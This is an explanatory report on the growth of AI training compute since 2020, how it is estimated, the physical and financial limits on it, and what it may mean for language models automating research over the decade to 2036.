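# Growth in training compute and what it implies for language models as research tools over the next ten years

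## What is being forecast, and the steps in the argument

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and researchers in many disciplines now use them at work. Many forecasts for the ten years from December 2026 start from these facts and predict that compute will keep growing, models will take over a rising share of research, and research will speed up. The predicted results range from better literature searches to systems that run whole research programmes without people.

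Forecasts of those outcomes need different amounts of evidence. A long record of growth in compute is good evidence that compute will keep growing, but much weaker evidence of how fast biology will advance in 2036.

### Language models, training and inference

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. In an example from Byun and Stuhlmüller, who built a research assistant on OpenAI's model GPT-3, GPT-3 gave "The dog chased the" a 12% chance of continuing with "cat", 6% with "man" and 5% with "car". Language models predict text in tokens, which are fragments that average about four characters of English in ChatGPT. Many tasks that do not look like prediction can be written as text to complete, such as a question followed by a blank or a scientific paper followed by the word "Summary".

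The program contains a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Training sets their values, and *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023) describes three stages. In pretraining, the network receives fragments of web pages, books and articles, and a procedure adjusts the parameters so that the real continuation becomes more probable. The second stage, instruction fine-tuning, uses examples of requests with good responses, because a network trained only to predict text may well continue "What's your name?" with "And how old are you?" In the third stage, human raters compare responses, and their preferences guide further adjustments. Developers have since put much more computation into the stages after pretraining, mainly to make models work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*,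 a September 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that these later stages could soon use as much compute as pretraining. Training compute includes pretraining and all the later stages.

Inference compute is the computation used in inference, when a trained model answers a question or carries out a task. In 2023 Korinek could treat it as a minor expense, because a query cost fractions of a cent while the computation to pretrain a model such as GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That comparison is now out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from inference-time scaling, which means letting a model spend more computation on intermediate steps before its final answer. Models also now work as agents that carry out long series of actions with software tools,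 sometimes for hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median use of coding agents in the company's research organisation at more than $600 of inference per person per day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A forecast that counts only training compute therefore omits part of what determines performance, as well as the daily cost of using the models.

### Counting operations and converting growth rates

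Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. FLOP is an amount, while FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOPS, or 10^15 operations a second, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Some authors, including Korinek, write "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount, so readers have to tell from context whether an amount or a rate is meant.

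Growth in compute is usually quoted either as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time. If compute multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* months it has multiplied by *g*^(*t*/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

If compute grows fivefold a year, its doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months, which matches Epoch AI's dashboard. Some sources instead measure growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

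| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 32x | about 1,000x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243x | about 59,000x |
| 4x | 6 months | 0.60 | about 1,000x | about 1 million x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 3,100x | about 10 million x |

Small differences in the growth rate compound into large ones over a decade. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast put growth in training compute at four to five times a year. Over ten years, the two ends of that seemingly narrow range differ by a factor of about nine.

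Better methods also let developers reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year. If a developer uses five times as much compute, and better methods have meanwhile halved the compute needed for the same performance, effective compute has risen tenfold.

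### Three uses in research

Research automation is the use of AI for research tasks that people did before, from a single step to a whole project. AI can be used as a tool, as an agent or as a replacement for the researcher. With a tool, a person asks for one thing, such as a piece of code or a list of relevant papers, checks it and decides what to do next. An agent can take on a bounded project. The person sets the question and the limits, and the agent plans the work, carries it out and hands over a result. A system that replaces the researcher would also choose which question is worth the effort and judge whether the answer is sound and worth building on.

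Researchers have proposed several scales of this kind. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, adopts three levels, tool, analyst and scientist, which are close to the division above. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six levels, from an ordinary computational tool at level 0 to a system at level 5 that finds important problems and invents concepts and methods without human intervention in the discovery process. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also numbers its levels from 0 to 5 but defines them differently. A system that runs experiments and uses the results to pick the next ones is at level 3 in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* and at level 4 in the survey. The survey also places the AI Scientist, a 2024 system by Lu and colleagues, at level 4. A high level describes how little a person has to intervene and is therefore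 not evidence of good science.

Judgment is the main difference between a bounded project and replacement. According to the survey, a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment. OpenAI's two targets differ in a similar way. Its "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and the company says it reached that goal by September 2026. It aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Even that system is meant to work under human supervision, so it would fall short of full replacement.

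As of December 2026, leading models are everyday tools and increasingly capable agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Those percentages are the agents' success rates on tasks of a fixed length, measured in human working time. Another common measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

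### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting much faster research by 2036 runs as follows.

1. Compute keeps growing. This fails if investors stop paying for ever larger training runs, or if suppliers cannot deliver the chips and electricity.
2. More compute makes better models. This fails if extra compute goes on reducing errors in text prediction but no longer adds abilities that anyone needs.
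3. Better models do more research tasks. This fails if the tests that show improvement consist of closed questions with known answers, while real research is mostly open-ended.
4. More automated tasks mean faster research. This fails if the tasks that remain for people and laboratories take as long as before and hold up everything else.
5. Faster AI research improves the models again. This fails if AI research depends on experiments that need scarce chips, so that additional ideas simply wait their turn.

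These steps are all matters of degree. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, models would still improve, but later. The steps also depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to assign each a probability and multiply. Epoch AI's forecast relies on a feedback loop in which better models raise expected revenue, which justifies more investment, which buys more compute. If models disappointed researchers and other customers, that loop would weaken and compute would grow more slowly.

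Sources disagree about which step is the weakest. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* argues that the main constraint on autonomous science today is the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust, not raw capability. Epoch AI considers compute the more likely bottleneck for AI progress, and notes that reliability has improved at least incrementally with scale. The two positions are compatible if reliability keeps rising with compute, but they conflict if it levels off, because a thousand times more compute would then produce many more proposals but few additional results that scientists could use without checking them.

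How much automating tasks speeds up research also varies by field. Epoch AI expects software and mathematics to gain most, since they need few physical experiments. In drug development, by contrast, the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 were already in the pipeline in 2025, so AI could make early-stage biology far more productive by then with hardly any effect on what reaches patients. This limit is weaker over a horizon to 2036, but it still applies.

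The feedback from AI research to better models should be treated separately because the rest of the argument does not depend on it. With weak feedback, the forecast is an extrapolation of growth that people pay for and direct, but strong feedback could make progress faster than any extrapolation. OpenAI, which is working towards this feedback and calls it recursive self-improvement, expects friction because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort, and compute may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed. Even for 2030, Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress will slow or plateau, for instance for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

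### Where the argument came from

The best-known statement of the belief in compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had won "by a large margin". In each of his examples, which include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge of the domain into their programs. This helped for a while, but then search or learning on a much larger scale overtook those programs. Sutton thinks the researchers' mistake was to plan as if the available computation were constant.

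Sutton's essay is a historical generalisation that gives no rates or dates. It also relies on the falling cost of each unit of computation, whereas forecasters now extend the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year since 2023, far less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Developers have made up most of the difference by spending more, and Sutton's history does not imply that budgets can keep rising as prices fall.

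In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that error in predicting text fell smoothly as each of the three increased, provided that the other two were not the bottleneck. Developers could now use the formulas to estimate a model's error before paying to train it, but not to predict which abilities would come with a lower error.

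Writers on language models as research assistants soon took up the idea. Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote their account in early 2022 at Ought, a machine learning lab whose product, Elicit, used GPT-3 and other models to find papers on a question and extract details such as the population studied. They gave no growth rate for compute, but reasoned that further improvement was easier to predict because most improvement had come from scaling up existing designs. Looking ten years ahead, they imagined each researcher with a "laboratory" of AI assistants, some less expert than the researcher and some more, with some delegating work to others, while the researcher stayed "in the architect's seat". They hedged heavily, writing that language models were "far from automating research" and might become good enough to produce papers without becoming good enough to evaluate arguments, in which case academic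 incentives would reward low-quality work.

In *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research*, a working paper from February 2023, Korinek (2023) tested 25 uses of language models and rated most of them useful or better, though deriving equations was rated only "experimental". Korinek cited a doubling of training compute every six months, or a thousandfold increase every five years, and added in the journal version that December that the trend would probably last "at least several more years". In both versions, Korinek expects assistants to write more and more of the content of papers while economists pose the questions and judge the output. Both versions also extend Sutton's lesson to economics, where sufficiently advanced systems might make economists' own work redundant. Korinek was slightly more cautious in December, changing the February prediction that AI research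 assistants "will graduate and become researchers of their own" to say that they "may". Neither version gives a date for this, and one can't be derived from the growth in compute alone.

Epoch AI connected more of these steps in its 2025 forecast. It projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, extended existing benchmark trends to match, and then asked what the resulting systems could do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. It declined to predict when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, arguing that nobody knows how much compute that requires or whether the benchmarks cover the hardest parts of human work. It listed substantial automation of AI research as one credible reason the trends might break.

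## How fast training compute has grown and why

The fivefold annual growth figure comes from a line fitted to estimates of individual models' training compute, many of which were made by outsiders. Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over six years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 4,000 and sixfold growth by about 47,000. Epoch AI estimates on its dashboard that training compute for the five largest models at any given time has risen roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

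### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Training compute for language models grew faster before 2020, so estimates of the growth rate depend on the starting year. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models rose 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Much of that growth was catching up, since early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0-fold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3) around the time of GPT-3's release.

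As a simple check, the same analysis started from GPT-3 and calculated how large later training runs would have been if compute had grown fourfold or fivefold a year. The table adds a row for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | starting point | starting point |
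| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |

All three later models fall between the two predictions, and the last two are closer to the prediction for fourfold growth. Training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year on average from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The fitted trend is steeper, probably because GPT-3 used much more compute than the other large models of 2020, so a line through the top five starts below it.

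The trend in training compute was much less clear before GPT-3. With only the data from that period, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3.2-fold annual growth for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Over five years, projections based on those two rates would differ by a factor of almost 50.

### Estimating a training run from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, the estimate takes one line:

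training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate training compute for Marin, an unusually open project. Marin's model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 23 billion of 535 billion. With 18 trillion tokens, the run needs 6 × 2.3 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^13, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a two-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Using the total parameter count instead would give an answer 23 times too high.

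The other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, that would be 246 million × 3,600 × 10^15, or 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The listed figure of 5 × 10^26 therefore implies a utilisation of about 56%.

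That utilisation is high compared with GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, this comes to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate of 2 × 10^25 implies a utilisation of only 31%. If xAI's utilisation was no higher, Grok 4 took about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth between the two models was threefold a year instead of fourfold. xAI may have done some of the training at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 runs twice as fast, and this could explain the higher figure. Epoch AI had to infer the chip-hours from details of the earlier Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

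### What secrecy does to the series

Developers of many leading models publish too little information to use either formula. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists two fallbacks, which are working back from a known training cost and inferring compute from benchmark scores. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute because better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less of it. Using them also makes the data partly circular for studying how performance depends on compute.

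According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish made a rare disclosure about training compute in December 2026. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the training stages after pretraining.

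Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the same thread, was one of the people who had guessed too high. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now favours about a quarter of that. Assuming 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000 halves the estimate, and assuming 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit halves it again. Nesov also points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

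An error of this size would change the long-run trend moderately. If every recent estimate were four times too high while the 2020 estimates were right, growth over six years would fall from fivefold to about fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. If all the estimates were off by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. More importantly, Anthropic's disclosure shows that the series follows the largest models, which are no longer necessarily the best. A model trained with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute can now be among the most capable.

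In mid-2026, the largest known training run was also still Grok 4, from mid-2025. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run of December 2026 at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as large. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centres, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in Memphis. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could complete such a run in a little over three months. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX says it was training Grok 5 there, but also renting out capacity at the Colossus sites to Anthropic. Until someone identifies a run of roughly that size, the evidence that growth has stayed at fivefold since mid-2025 is weak.

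### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into its physical sources by fitting a separate trend to each. The shares in the last column are based on the logarithms of the growth rates, because the sources' effects multiply.

| Source | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | about 40% |
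| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, short of the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured for training compute over the same period. The gap arises mainly because many models lack a figure for the number of chips or the length of the run, so each trend rests on a different sample. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Rising utilisation may also explain part of the gap. It appears to have grown about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and the uncertainty interval includes no growth.

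Run length has grown a little more slowly since 2020. Epoch AI found that it grew 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. At that rate, a one-month run would grow to more than five months in five years, which is one reason to doubt that longer runs can keep adding to compute growth. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.4 leaves about 3.6-fold a year from the number and speed of chips. If chips kept getting 1.41 times faster each year, developers must have increased the number of chips per run by about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.69-fold in the table. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the number of chips accounts for a larger share of growth among the five largest models (about 48%) than among the ten largest.

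### Costs and chip prices

The growth can also be split into higher spending and cheaper computation. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold, close to the measured trend. By this estimate, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one quarter. Compute for all AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending too.

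The agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The price figure covers only the years since 2023. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. With Epoch AI's alternative estimate of a 1.35-fold price improvement, the product is 4.7-fold, still inside the interval. Older cost data fit less well. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Even with the higher estimate of price improvement, that supports compute growth of only 3.6-fold a year.

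Cost and compute estimates also share inputs, so a single error can affect both. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which is essentially 246 million chip-hours at a rental price of about $2 each. Its second method adds the chips' loss of value during the run to the electricity bill. It gives the same total but uses the same chip-hours. If xAI used half as many chip-hours, both the compute and the cost would be half as large, and the two estimates would still appear consistent.

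### What the companies spend

Company accounts offer more independent evidence, though they cover much more than training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the money goes to SpaceX, a competitor. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month at the full rate until May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes, but either side can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice.

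OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the amount of computation this capacity could do grew faster, about 17-fold over the same two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

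Only a small part of a developer's compute budget pays for the final training run of any one model. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. Grok 4's estimated training cost would be about 1% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

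So a company can afford a much larger run and still decide against it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed them for its users and experiments. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s would have been about 12% of OpenAI's capacity. Fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending therefore makes continued growth in the largest runs possible, but is only weak evidence that it is happening.

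### Training compute after reinforcement learning

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, effectively all training compute went to pretraining. Developers have since expanded the later stages, which rely on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. It adds abilities that the error in predicting text does not measure.

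It also makes both methods of estimation less reliable. The formula based on parameters and tokens covers only pretraining. To extend it, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many were used to update the parameters. Counting chip-hours covers the whole process, but a model writes its attempts one token at a time, which tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Applying a utilisation figure from pretraining would then overstate the total.

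Epoch AI encountered an early version of this problem with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute to generate their own data by simulating games. Epoch AI excluded them from its preferred trend as outliers. Including them lowers estimated growth among the largest models since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Excluding two unusual systems was reasonable, but leading language models now generate training data in a similar way, and a trend estimate can't leave them all out.

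Adding the later stages to the total also makes pretraining appear to grow faster than it does. Suppose reinforcement learning went from none of training compute in 2020 to half of it in 2026. If the total grew fivefold a year, pretraining would have grown about 4.5-fold a year. The difference is modest over six years, but most of it would fall in the last two, when developers expanded reinforcement learning, and those years matter most for extending the trend.

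Compute is also getting harder to attribute to individual models. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by training Fable 5.0 further, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. An estimate for Opus 4.8 could include or exclude a share of the compute used for Mythos 5, and one total might be several times the other. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how developers allocate their compute. Those figures could show how much goes to each stage of training, but a data series that lists compute by model would still need a rule for counting compute that several models share.

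## How long the growth can continue, with three paths to 2036

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely, because each increase takes more chips, electricity and money than the one before. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible in 2030 if suppliers expanded roughly as planned. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 400 times Grok 4's. The estimate covered what suppliers could deliver, but not whether anyone would pay for it.

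| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | current chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

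Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. In its 2025 report, it instead extended the recent trend in each input to 2030. The largest training run would then take about 10^29 FLOP and 10 GW, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. Training datasets would keep growing 2.7-fold a year, and the world's installed AI computing capacity 2.3-fold. These projections show what staying on trend would require. There is now some evidence from 2026 on whether suppliers and investors will provide it.

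### Electric power

Power needs grow more slowly than compute, as an example in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast shows. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

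That is still a lot of power for one site. The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and all US data centres together drew a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. Developers can split a run between sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra, but they still have to connect each site to a power supply. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, power plants recently waited five years on average to connect to the grid, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, which favours generating power on site. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply would add about 40% to the cost of the chips.

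Builders have kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now have about 1 GW. At that pace, one would reach 10 GW in a little under three years, in time for the 2030 projection.

### Chip manufacture

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be around 100 million. In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, with further gains from faster chips.

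Chipmakers have done well against that forecast. They had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would pass 100 million in late 2027, well before 2030. Google's supplier Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 by shipping about 65% more chips, each of them more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

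The amount of compute sold grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Data and communication delay

Data is the least certain of the physical limits. The 2024 forecast estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion. A common rule of thumb is one parameter for every 20 training tokens, so a model trained on all 500 trillion would have 25 trillion parameters and take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP to train. Images and video might add as much data as text does, but it is unclear how much they would improve reasoning.

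In its 2025 report, Epoch AI thought developers might use up public text before 2027. It did not expect this to stop the growth in compute, because reinforcement learning lets models generate their own training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model produced trillions of tokens while attempting them. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. For data in general, Epoch AI estimated that generating a training set could take about as much compute as training on it. If so, a shortage of text would increase the compute needed for progress but would not make larger runs impossible.

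Communication delay matters at a much larger scale. A model learns from text in batches and updates its parameters after each batch before starting the next. More chips can process a batch faster, but they must exchange results, and each exchange takes a minimum time. Developers can make batches larger to reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each update.

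Epoch AI considers a run spread across data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel the loop and each update takes two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. The 20-to-1 rule gives 7 × 10^14 parameters and a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre lead to a similar limit. No run planned for this decade comes near that limit, but ten years of fivefold growth would exceed it.

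### Run length

Longer runs have supplied about a third of past growth, and they have an economic limit. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date. An earlier start gives the run more time but commits it to older algorithms and chips. If progress in both makes an hour of training *G* times more productive each year, the useful compute from a run of *L* years is proportional to

*L* × *G*^(−*L*)

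which is largest at *L* = 1 / ln *G*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes *G* about 4.05 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own result. Its confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit. At sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months.

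If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. They may already have stopped lengthening. The 2025 report mentions accounts of leading developers settling at about two months, which would leave room for a one-time fourfold increase. Once run length stops growing, developers can sustain fivefold annual growth in compute only if more and faster chips provide all of it. Since 2020, those chip improvements have provided roughly 3.6-fold growth a year.

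### Money

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 10 GW projected for the largest training run of 2030 would cost $500 billion, more than double the 2025 report's estimate for the cluster. The Information also cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, and that meeting it would take almost $7 trillion. It describes capital as the primary bottleneck.

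Large technology companies are already spending most or all of the cash they earn. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to a Chinese broker's note summarised in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), the four companies' capital payments rose 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow rose only 10%. Only Microsoft still covered its investment with cash from operations.

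Further growth therefore relies more on borrowing, and lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom agreed to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit on growth in the near term. This case supports that conclusion, though most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's and Google's credit as well as Anthropic's.

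Forecasters expect spending to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine large American and Chinese companies will grow 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that part of the increase comes from higher equipment prices. Computing capacity will therefore grow less than spending.

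### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI used figures from mid-2025 to estimate how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment.

| Step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
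| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would move that to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold increase, so the last project's lead time would be less than two years longer. The five-year delay depends on investors waiting to see what each stage earns before they fund the next, which makes the delays accumulate.

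Epoch AI raises several objections to its own argument. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may learn to judge a model's commercial value from tests instead of waiting for sales. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the effect could be half as large.

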